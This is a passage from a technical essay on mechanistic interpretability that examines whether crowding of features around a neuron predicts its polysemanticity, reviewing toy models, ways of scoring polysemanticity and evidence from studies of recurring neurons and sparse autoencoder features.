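The training data also make the effect more likely, because no two features are ever on together. If two paired features were on together at equal strength, they would cancel and the network would output zero for both. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features came on independently and often enough. A co-author of the post replied that unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice, but agreed that it would be worth measuring how much co-occurrence matters.

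Another limitation is that the penalty on activity is uncommon in real training. A later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), reports that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes a related hypothesis that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, may lead to polysemantic neurons by encouraging redundant representations.

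*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a way to separate features that share a neuron by accident. One would copy the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to the incoming weights and train a bit longer, in the hope that each copy takes over one of the features. If the features did separate, that would not show that the sharing was accidental. The copy adds a neuron to the layer, so features that shared a neuron because there were too few might also separate.

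### One clean response in a crowded plane

A neuron's polysemanticity can also change while its crowding stays the same. Suppose a ReLU neuron reads along the first spoke of the pentagon, and every feature has strength 1 when it is on. With no bias, the neuron responds to three of the five features: its own at 1 and the two neighbours at 0.309 each. With a bias of −0.35, it responds only to its own feature, but its location and its crowding score of 2.5 are unchanged.

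As with the earlier bias of −0.31, the two neighbours still activate the neuron when they occur together. A threshold of 0.65 prevents this but makes the true response much weaker.

| Features that are on | No threshold | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own feature | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| One neighbour | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Both neighbours | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Its own feature and one at 144 degrees | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

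How clean the neuron looks therefore depends on how often features occur. Suppose the five features turn on independently and the neuron's threshold is 0.35. If each feature is on 1% of the time, about 1% of the neuron's activations are false alarms, compared with about 8% if each is on 10% of the time. Strength also matters, because a neighbour at strength 1.2 contributes 0.37 and can trigger the neuron on its own.

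Shi and colleagues give a bound that extends this to larger spaces. If at most k features are on, each with strength at most 1, and the cosine between any two directions is at most μ in absolute value, the interference can't exceed kμ. With ten features on and cosines of at most 0.04, a threshold of 0.4 keeps a neuron silent unless its own feature is on, however many features the space holds. The refusal-related features that Khan and colleagues examined in learned dictionaries have much closer neighbours than this, so the bound is too loose to be useful there. A neuron for one of those features can stay selective only if the feature's close neighbours are off most of the time.

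The gated neurons described earlier have no bias, but the gate can do a similar job. A feature that overlaps with the linear vector has little effect while the gate is nearly closed. A test on these models would have to account for how often the gate opens and which features open it.

### The same packing with different neurons

Trained toy networks also show the effect of thresholds. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a random projection. They then trained a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, followed by a linear layer, to recover the features. Because the projection was fixed, training could move the neurons but not the features. Each feature was on with probability 1/64, so inputs contained eight active features on average. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than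 99.9% of its summed responses to all 512 features, each presented alone.

Jermyn and colleagues trained networks at different learning rates and found that they reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. When the researchers started the biases at about −1 and let them decay slowly towards zero, training produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried. The 65 polysemantic neurons that remained together added a small, nearly linear correction to the output.

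This is good evidence that the way features are packed doesn't determine how polysemantic the neurons are. It doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the read vectors changed along with the biases. The measure is also lenient, because presenting features one at a time misses the false alarms that occur when several neighbouring features are active together.

The same experiments also varied sparsity while holding the packing constant. Monosemantic neurons became less common once more than about 16 features were active at a time, and they had almost disappeared at about 128. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, neurons instead became more polysemantic as features became rarer, because those networks learned their own packing and could pack in more features when the features were rarer. Sparsity therefore encourages crowding but also makes a given amount of crowding less harmful,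 so a test that compares neurons for rare features with neurons for frequent ones could find either group more polysemantic.

### Crowds of related features

A region can also be crowded because its features are related in meaning. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of text. When they compressed the lists to 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when training penalised large weights.

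Overlap inside such a cluster can be useful. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, so when both are present, interference from one helps reconstruct the other. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it appeared alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. Prieto and colleagues also found that no two months had perpendicular directions, but a linear decoder still recovered the months almost perfectly.

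A neuron that reads from the middle of a cluster like this responds to many related features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are unrelated, so by that definition the neuron would be monosemantic even though it reads from one of the densest parts of the space. Ivanov and colleagues similarly distinguish features that share dimensions because they are related, such as the days of the week, from features that share them because they rarely co-occur, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. The crowding formulas score both kinds in the same way.

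Counting only unrelated neighbours to fix this risks a false agreement, because the crowding and polysemanticity measures could match simply by using the same judgements of what is related. It would be safer to compute crowding without those judgements and to record separately how similar the neighbours are in meaning.

### What a defender of the location claim can reply

A defender can accept all of these constructions and still argue, with some justification, that they are rare in trained networks. Multiplication can account for a neuron that fires when either of two quantities is large, but it poorly explains one that fires for city names and date formats. By its own account, the essay that collects such cases has no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. But nobody has shown that the cases are rare. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether most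 polysemanticity in real networks is incidental. If MLP neurons hold no superposition at all, as one view has it, rotated or accidental sharing would be normal.

Thresholds are harder to dismiss as rare, because every ReLU neuron with a negative bias has one. A defender of the location claim would do better to argue that it holds on average. Among neurons with the same threshold, those with more close neighbours have more chances to fire for the wrong feature. If thresholds are unrelated to crowding, this tendency should also appear in a large sample of neurons with varying thresholds.

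Training may well set neurons' thresholds according to crowding. A neuron in a dense region has more interference to suppress, and in Jermyn and colleagues' networks the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases. If biases are most negative where features are densest, crowding and polysemanticity could be uncorrelated even though crowding causes the interference. In that case, finding no correlation would not refute the location claim. A fairer test would compare neurons with similar biases whose neighbouring features are on about equally often.

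The claim about averages treats crowding only as a risk factor for polysemanticity, so it allows many exceptions and can't by itself explain why a particular neuron is polysemantic. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things and lies in a crowded region, there is reason to suspect crowding as the cause, but chance, a rotated basis or a low threshold remain possible until someone has checked for them.

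## How to measure how polysemantic a neuron is

A test of the location claim needs two scores for each neuron, one for crowding and one for polysemanticity, and they must not be computed from the same quantities. The crowding formulas use the neuron's read or write vector and a dictionary of feature directions. If the polysemanticity score also uses either the vector or the dictionary, geometry alone can make the two scores agree or disagree. The safest starting point is to collect inputs that activate the neuron and compare them with one another using a method that doesn't use the model.

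### Facets and unrelated meanings

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, call a neuron faceted if it responds to several things that share a meaning, such as a cutlery neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons. A neuron that fires for dice and poetry is polysemantic. They admit that the distinction is subjective, because nobody has defined what counts as sharing a meaning.

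A score needs a threshold for how far apart two meanings must be to count as separate, and the choice of threshold can reverse the result. Suppose distances between meanings run from 0 to 1, knives, forks and spoons are 0.3 apart from one another, and dice and poetry are 0.9 apart. The table shows how many groups remain after merging all meanings closer than a given threshold.

| Merge below | Cutlery neuron | Dice-and-poetry neuron |
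|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 groups | 2 groups |
| 0.5 | 1 group | 2 groups |
| 0.95 | 1 group | 1 group |

Counting groups at the finest grain makes the cutlery neuron look more polysemantic than the other neuron. The mean distance between groups avoids this problem because it doesn't rise simply because there are more groups. At this grain, it is 0.3 for the cutlery neuron and 0.9 for the other.

Real neurons raise the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues found one that detected the titles of research papers almost perfectly on a balanced test, but in ordinary text paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section titles accounted for the rest. Whether that neuron has one meaning or two depends on whether "title" counts as one concept. They also found several neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete but responded to anything about the sport. The hockey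 neuron was an exception, as it appeared to respond to text about Canada.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the grain. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to many unrelated phrases, yet in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would probably call it monosemantic. A random sample can also miss rare meanings. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron is monosemantic, even in their cleanest case, a neuron that fires on French text.

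### Grouping a neuron's strongest inputs

An early automatic method came from Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*. Let h be the stream vector that the neuron reads and r its read vector. The neuron embedding of an input is

e = h ⊙ r

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry without adding up the results. The sum of the entries of e is the dot product r · h, so e records how each coordinate contributed to the neuron's response. The distance between two inputs is 1 minus the cosine of their embeddings, and a clustering algorithm merges the closest groups until the remaining ones are more than 0.5 apart. The number of groups or the mean distance then serves as a polysemanticity score.

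Foote applied this to every neuron in the smallest GPT-2, using up to 100 inputs per neuron that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum. One neuron's inputs fell into six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another neuron's main behaviour outnumbered a second one by almost 50 to 1, so a person reading a few examples would easily miss the second. Clustering h multiplied by the read vector, rather than h alone, reduced the typical distance within groups from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73.

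This score is useful for reading a neuron's examples but unsuitable for testing the location claim, because it contains the read vector r. Suppose each input consists of a single feature, and two features each have cosine c with r but are otherwise unrelated. The cosine between the features is then c². If the entries of r are distributed like random normal numbers, the cosine between their neuron embeddings is about 3c²/(1 + 2c²). The cosine distance between the embeddings is therefore about 0.89 for c = 0.2, but only 0.5 for c = 0.5, which is close enough to merge. A neuron with close neighbours would therefore tend to look less polysemantic, regardless of what those neighbours represent.

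The score also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. Neuron A in the earlier example reads along (0.707, 0.707) and responds to features at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two embeddings are (0.707, 0) and (0, 0.707), and the distance between them is 1. If we rotate the whole space so that the neuron reads along (1, 0), its responses stay the same, but both embeddings become (0.707, 0) and the distance drops to 0.

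Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, avoid both problems by comparing inputs in a separate model. They studied the image classifier ResNet-50, whose counterpart to a neuron is a channel. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most and converted them to vectors with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space. They then sorted the patches into between two and five clusters and computed three quantities:

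- S, the silhouette score, measures how well the clusters separate. If a patch is on average a distance a from its own cluster and b from the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, it is 0.75. S is the average over patches, for whichever number of clusters makes it highest.
- Q is the normalised mutual information between clusters and the class labels of the images. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other.
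- D measures how clearly one can name the clusters. For each cluster, it is the similarity to the best-matching caption minus the similarity to the second best, averaged over clusters.

Each quantity can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare it with 20 randomised versions. If these have mean μ and standard deviation s, the calibrated value of S is

Ŝ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = (S − μ)/s,

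and similarly for Q and D. The Polysemanticity Index is the product Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂. A channel at chance level on all three scores 0.5³ = 0.125.

The index separated real channels from randomised ones well. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random real channel outranks a random randomised one, was 0.987 in the last block of the network and 0.940 in the block before it. The median channel in the last block also scored higher than three quarters of the channels in the earlier block. One high-scoring channel responded to both column-like structures and foliage, while a channel that responded consistently to dog faces scored lower.

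Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth, but their comparison favours later layers. The high-scoring channels in the earlier block respond to textures and patterns such as fur, stripes and latticework, which occur in many image classes. A channel that responded to two unrelated textures would have a low Q. The later channels respond to features such as dog faces and car wheels, which match class labels better. The result could therefore mean only that later features are easier to name. In language models, Gurnee and colleagues found indirect signs of the opposite pattern, with the most superposition in the first quarter of the layers.

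The index has other weaknesses. Its null for S rotates all the patch vectors together, which preserves every distance and so leaves the patches exactly as clustered as before. This description is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 1.000 that the paper reports for Ŝ alone in the last block. A better null would draw artificial patches from a single cloud with the same mean and spread. D does not compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both match "dog" could score well. The index also does not distinguish facets from unrelated meanings, because knives and forks in separate, well-labelled clusters would raise it as much as dice and poetry.

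The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches per channel instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking, even though the top 40 patches are all among the top 50. Changing the text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21 for D.

Scores based on how similar a neuron's activating inputs are depend heavily on the model that compares the inputs. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average cosine similarity between images in three encoders. It was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A common monosemanticity score, the weighted average similarity of the images that activate a unit, was also highest in CLIP and lowest in DINOv3. A raw similarity of 0.5 may therefore indicate a clear theme in DINOv3, but it is about average for images in CLIP.

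Their alternative does not need CLIP or any other outside encoder. It describes each image by the set of SAE features the image activates, and scores a feature by how much those sets overlap between the images that activate that feature. For two images, the overlap is the number of active features they share divided by the number active in either. This method is a poor choice for testing the location claim, because the crowding score would probably come from the same kind of dictionary. If a dictionary splits one concept into several close variants that activate together, the variants would raise both the overlap and the crowding.

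### Describing each group in words

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, developed a method for language models that compares descriptions of the inputs. PRISM works as follows:

1. Run a large collection of 512-token texts through the model, and take 1,000 texts spread across the top 1% of the neuron's average activation.
2. Convert the texts to vectors with a separate sentence encoder, and sort them into five clusters.
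3. Give a language model the 20 most activating texts in each cluster, with the most activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
4. Convert the five descriptions to vectors and average the cosines between all pairs. A low average indicates a polysemantic neuron.

Sampling across the top 1% helps with neurons like the "Schönhe" one, whose few strongest inputs are unrepresentative. PRISM also handles facets better than a count of clusters does. It always produces five clusters, even for a neuron with one meaning, but five descriptions that all concern cutlery will be similar. One GPT-2 XL neuron from an earlier list of possibly monosemantic neurons received descriptions that included quantities and time periods, personal opinions, and indefinite articles.

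Seven people rated the coherence of the descriptions for eight neurons and SAE features, and their ratings mostly followed PRISM's scores. For one polysemantic neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and the PRISM score was 0.38. Eight cases are too few to tell how well this agreement would hold across a layer. Kopf and colleagues found no consistent change in polysemanticity with depth in the four models they examined.

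A low score is hard to interpret if the descriptions are wrong. To check them, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each description and compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. They measured how well the activations separated the two sets by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 XL, the AUROC averaged 0.65 over all five descriptions and 0.85 for the best of the five. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding averages were 0.52 and 0.71.

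The best-of-five figures need a separate baseline, because the best of five guesses is usually better than chance. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still reached an AUROC of 0.65. Increasing the number of clusters from one to ten raised the best description's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.88 but lowered the average from 0.75 to 0.61, as coherent groups split into fragments.

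The Llama results show why the baseline matters. Descriptions of a single Llama neuron were often about as dissimilar as randomly assigned ones. Kopf and colleagues take this to mean that the neurons respond to more diverse things. But five inaccurate descriptions would also be dissimilar, and the average AUROC of 0.52 makes inaccuracy at least as plausible an explanation.

Polysemanticity scores based on language can conflict with scores based on appearance. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested image classifiers that predict through a layer of learned concepts. One score measured how much a vision-language model's descriptions varied across the image regions that activated each concept. The other clustered those regions by their appearance in DINOv2, an image encoder. The first score ranked two models among the most polysemantic, whereas the second was more consistent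 with earlier user studies that found them highly monosemantic. Alshami and colleagues prefer the second for that reason, and point out that one phrase can cover things that look quite different. The same conflict could arise for any neuron, although these learned concepts are not ordinary neurons.

### Scoring a single explanation

A less direct approach is to write one explanation of a neuron and test how well it predicts the neuron's activity. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons, then had a model use each explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token. They scored the explanations by the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and only about 1.7% accounted for more than half of the variation. Kopf and colleagues tested a sample of these explanations with their own method and found an average AUROC of 0.64.

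An explanation can fail because the neuron is polysemantic, but also because the explainer missed the pattern, the pattern is hard to put into words or the predicting model is weak. The other 98% of neurons were therefore not necessarily all polysemantic.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) show how much prediction scores depend on the explainer. Their system breaks a first explanation into simple conditions, clusters the conditions into distinct concepts and repeatedly rewrites an explanation for each concept, using its prediction score as feedback. The rewriting raised average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer they tested, to between 0.39 and 0.66, with the same neurons and number of concepts. These scores cannot be compared directly with those from 2023, because the models, texts and explanations differ.

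The number of concepts is closer to a polysemanticity score. It averaged about five per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It doesn't simply follow the explanation score. Of the four Llama layers tested, the last had the fewest concepts per neuron (4.48) but the second-lowest explanation score (0.411). However, the count depends on how finely concepts are divided, and an explainer that lists more conditions at the start could produce a higher count.

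### Shared words and shared meanings

A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers would look polysemantic on most of these scores. It may simply detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens, using 407 ambiguous English words in sentences that people had labelled with the intended sense. They compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

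| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the target word and computed how much they overlapped. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing only a word produced more overlap than sharing only a meaning. They summarise the difference as

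R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same).

If the effects of word and meaning are additive, which their checks support, the word's share of the total effect is (1 + R)/2. In the smallest GPT-2, R falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to 65%. The measurement is somewhat biased towards the word because it is taken at the word's own position.

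To study individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa define a sense selectivity index,

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / s

where μ_A and μ_B are the neuron's average activations for the two senses of a word and s is the pooled standard deviation. A neuron is sense-selective if the index is above 2, and sense-blind if it is below 0.5 and the neuron is reasonably active. They separately identified word-form detectors, which respond consistently to one word and differently to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

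The 67.3% is a share of word-form detectors, not of all neurons or all polysemantic ones. The selection also favours the result, because a neuron that responded to only one sense of a word would not respond consistently to the word. But the index is noisy, with only about ten sentences per sense. If activations are roughly normal, about 72% of neurons with no real difference between senses would score below 0.5. Since 67.3% is close to that, the true share of detectors that don't distinguish between senses could be much higher.

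A low index alone is not enough to conclude that a feature is a word detector. Ait Hou and Hwa describe an SAE feature that responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and attribute this to word form. But the feature is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it may respond to something very general or to nothing in particular.

The 67.3% figure makes the confound's effect on existing scores look clearer than it is. On this dataset, among input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word. Correcting for word-form detectors reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa regard this as a lower bound because they corrected for only 50 detectors per word.

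A neuron that detects the word "bank" needs only one feature, the word itself, and could be in an uncrowded region of feature space. But clustering its inputs by topic would produce two distant groups and a high polysemanticity score. Even a modest number of such word detectors would weaken the correlation between polysemanticity scores and crowding, including when the location claim is true of every other neuron.

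### Choosing a score

The right score depends on what one wants to find out. In a toy network with known features, one can measure directly how much of a neuron's activity comes from a single feature or group. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) does this for inputs that belong to 25 known clusters. A neuron that responds equally to all 25 scores 1/25 = 0.04, which serves as one baseline. A second baseline randomises the directions of the neurons' weight vectors but keeps their lengths, which shows how much specialisation could arise by chance.

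| Purpose | Score | Null |
|---|---|---|
| Test the location claim in a language model | Mean distance between groups of inputs or their PRISM descriptions | Random inputs, or descriptions of other neurons, in the same encoder |
| Find image channels with several nameable meanings | Polysemanticity Index, with its three parts reported separately | A single cloud for S, shuffled clusters for Q, unrelated captions for D |
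| Check whether one explanation is enough for a neuron | Explanation score | An explanation of another neuron |
| Study a toy network | Share of activity from one known feature | Equal shares, and randomised weights |

For the location claim, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Sample inputs across a range of activation strengths, and treat the two poles of a gated neuron separately.
2. Group the inputs with an encoder that uses neither the neuron's weights nor the dictionary behind the crowding score.
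3. Divide the mean distance between groups by the value for the same number of random inputs grouped in the same way, so that 1 means "no more alike than chance".
4. Repeat the calculation with finer and coarser groups and with a second encoder.
5. Set aside neurons whose groups share a word, and test whether they distinguish its senses.

Even with an outside encoder, the two scores may not be fully independent. Inputs for related features, such as the months, will look similar in the encoder too, so neurons that read from clusters of these features will lower the correlation between the scores.

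Some results suggest that a score is measuring something other than polysemanticity. If a neuron's descriptions predict its activations no better than another neuron's descriptions would, their variety is weak evidence about how polysemantic the neuron is. If better wording raises the score, the score depends partly on the explainer, and if changing the encoder changes the ranking of neurons, the ranking depends partly on the encoder.

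An unreliable score can also hide a real relationship. One can estimate reliability by splitting each neuron's inputs into two random halves, scoring the neuron on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores across neurons. Suppose the true correlation between crowding and polysemanticity is 0.5, and two such sets of scores correlate at 0.42. Even with a perfect measure of crowding, the expected observed correlation would be 0.5 × √0.42, or about 0.32.

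## Whether crowding predicts polysemanticity in trained networks

The location claim can be tested directly by scoring every neuron in a layer of a trained network for crowding and for polysemanticity, then checking whether the two scores rise together. A brief search of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that has done this. Some similar studies compare whole layers, derive crowding from a theory instead of measuring it, or measure crowding around learned features rather than neurons. One study uses the number of features near each neuron as its measure of polysemanticity, but that number also measures crowding, so the test would be circular.

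### Early and middle layers

The oldest evidence comes from sparse probing. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to detect a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer. With k = 1, the classifier uses only the single neuron that best tracks the property. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", many neurons in the early layers distinguished the compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its two words. On a wider range of text, these neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security", but the summed activations of three of them separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens.

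The middle layers contained neurons that each seemed to respond to one context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Fixing the French neuron at zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8% and hardly changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, the same experiment raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that two-word phrases are easy to pack tightly because only one such phrase can end at any given token, so two of them never interfere by being active at once. They inferred the packing from the weights rather than measuring it. In their idealised construction for squeezing many phrases into a few dimensions, neurons need long read vectors and strongly negative biases. In the trained models, the product of read-vector length and bias was far more extreme in the first quarter of the layers than later.

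This pattern fits the location claim at the level of layers, but it is weak evidence about individual neurons. Early and middle layers represent different kinds of features, so they could differ in polysemanticity for reasons unrelated to crowding. The weight pattern is also ambiguous, because in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases.

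The study does count against one alternative explanation, that the neurons look mixed only because the features lie at arbitrary angles to them. If so, random combinations of neurons should detect compound words as well as single neurons do, but single neurons did better.

The difference between layers could confound a later test. Suppose the early layers are more crowded and, for separate reasons, more polysemantic. Pooling neurons from all layers would then produce a correlation even if crowding had no effect on polysemanticity within any layer.

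### Neurons that recur across models

The description of a "crowded" background comes from Dravid and colleagues, who compared neurons with each other. They studied "Rosetta Neurons", their term for neurons with similar activation patterns in independently trained models. To find them, they ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through two models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated partner.

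The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7 in language models of roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Image models had a similar range of exponents. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of its neurons that match is about 40% as large. In a comparison of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17%) matched in the smallest model and 5,178 of 98,304 (5%) in the largest.

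Two controls suggest that the matching procedure doesn't produce this pattern by itself. Untrained networks had few matches and no consistent trend with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions for one of the two models, the number of matches dropped to between 20 and 100.

They then compared how selective the matched and unmatched neurons were, using three measures:

- For language models, they computed the cosine between a neuron's write vector and the output direction of every token in the vocabulary. They took the excess kurtosis of these cosines, which is high if the neuron promotes a few tokens much more than the rest.
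- For Pythia and the image model OpenCLIP, they computed the excess kurtosis of the neuron's input before the nonlinearity. This is high if the neuron is usually quiet and occasionally gets a very strong input.
- For OpenCLIP, they also showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether the images shared a single coherent visual feature.

On all three, the matched neurons became more selective as models grew. The unmatched neurons stayed about the same or became less selective, so the gap widened.

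These measures are only loosely related to polysemanticity. The first concerns what a neuron writes, so it gives no direct information about what the neuron responds to. The second depends on how rarely a neuron is active as well as on how many meanings it has. A neuron that detects one feature, which is on for 1% of tokens, has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A neuron that responds equally to four independent features, each on for 0.1% of tokens, has an excess kurtosis of about 250, so it would look more selective despite having four meanings.

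The third measure comes closest to testing the location claim, but it relies on a neuron's strongest inputs, so it can miss the neuron's other meanings. Dravid and colleagues treat all three measures as proxies that are informative about populations of neurons.

In one example, they used a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages. It recovered nearly all of them, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09. But the second neuron seemed to respond to web programming and related languages, so it may have had one broad meaning instead of several unrelated ones.

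#### Where the crowded background comes from

None of these experiments measured crowding. The crowded background comes from a mathematical model that Dravid and colleagues built to explain the power law. It ranks features by importance, with the importance of feature r proportional to r^(−β) for some β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score

s = (variance that the feature contributes to its best neuron) / (all other variance in that neuron).

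The network is assumed to choose the scores that maximise

Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where wᵣ is the importance of feature r, N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clean feature even cleaner is worth less than making a noisy one somewhat cleaner. The best allocation is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to rank r₀, and 0 for the rest.

For example, if β = 2 and r₀ = 100, the tenth feature has an isolation score of 99, the fiftieth has a score of 3 and the ninetieth has a score of about 0.23. Features beyond the hundredth get no isolation. The network still represents them but spreads them over many neurons. A feature produces a matching neuron in two models if its score exceeds some threshold above 1.

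As N grows, r₀, and therefore the number of matched neurons, grows in proportion to N^(1/β), more slowly than the total number of neurons. The most important features become cleaner, while the average isolation of the remaining features, which make up the crowded background, goes to zero.

The model assumes that the network represents more features than it has neurons, and that this remains true as the network grows. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still only a hypothesis for large language models. If it's false, the theory gives no reason to expect a crowded background.

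The power law is also a weak test of the theory, because any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β above 1. The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues reproduced both the power law and the widening gap in simulations, but they built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons. The simulations therefore show that the matching procedure can detect such a pattern, but not whether trained networks have it.

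The widening gap is better evidence, since the theory predicts it and a less specific theory might not. The assumption that important features get their own neurons also has some support. When Dravid and colleagues silenced the 2,672 matched neurons in Pythia-160M, about 7% of the total, the model became much worse at predicting text. Silencing the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers did much less damage.

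However, unmatched neurons could be polysemantic without any crowding. If a network represents a few features at an angle to its neurons, as in the rotated examples from earlier, the neurons would be polysemantic. A second training run might produce a different angle, and the neurons from the two runs would then fail to match.

Even if the theory is right, it supports a different claim from the location claim. In the theory, crowding is a shortage of neurons relative to features in the space of hidden activations. The theory does not describe how features are arranged around a read vector in the residual stream. It also treats all the unmatched neurons as one background, so it can't predict which of them are more polysemantic.

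### Crowding around learned features

Lim and colleagues measured crowding, but around the features in sparse autoencoders. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia-70m, identical except for their random starting weights. They called a feature stable if both of the other autoencoders contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and unstable if neither did. They excluded features with a match in only one. They wanted to predict stability from a single autoencoder, without training the others.

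Crowding, measured as a feature's mean cosine similarity to its ten nearest features, was the best single predictor, with an AUROC of 0.816. How often a feature fired had an AUROC of only 0.610, and adding it to crowding raised the AUROC only to 0.818. A classifier using all six statistics tested reached 0.869. Crowding was also the best single predictor in GPT-2 small, although its AUROC there was only 0.698.

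Crowded features reappeared across training runs more often than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. They had expected isolated features to be more stable because every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas a crowded region would leave some freedom in how to place the features.

One explanation they offer is that crowded regions contain important concepts that the network has to represent in every training run, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights. This would fit the clusters of related words that Prieto and colleagues found.

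The result could have been an artefact, because crowding and stability are both computed from cosines between features. To check whether dense packing alone could produce it, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the second dictionary, which keeps all the angles within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the first. After the rotation, no features matched across the two dictionaries with a cosine of 0.7, so the researchers labelled the best-matching features as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.501).

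The rotation doesn't rule out that a crowded feature has a match because several different features lie nearby in the other dictionary, so Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched features fired on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest for the most crowded features.

These controls make the finding fairly convincing for features, at least in small models and with autoencoders that saw their training data in the same order. But the finding does not involve neurons, since a feature's neighbours are other features and its stability depends on how the autoencoder trains. It therefore does not show whether a neuron that reads from a dense region responds to several of the features there.

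It does suggest that the location claim could have the direction of the effect wrong. Matched neurons seem cleaner, and stable features are more crowded. If matched neurons mostly respond to stable features, clean neurons might be in the denser regions. This is speculative because the studies define "recurring" differently. Dravid and colleagues compared different language models, while Lim and colleagues compared dictionaries for one model. Settling the question would require a measurement on the same neurons.

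### Learned features that copy neurons

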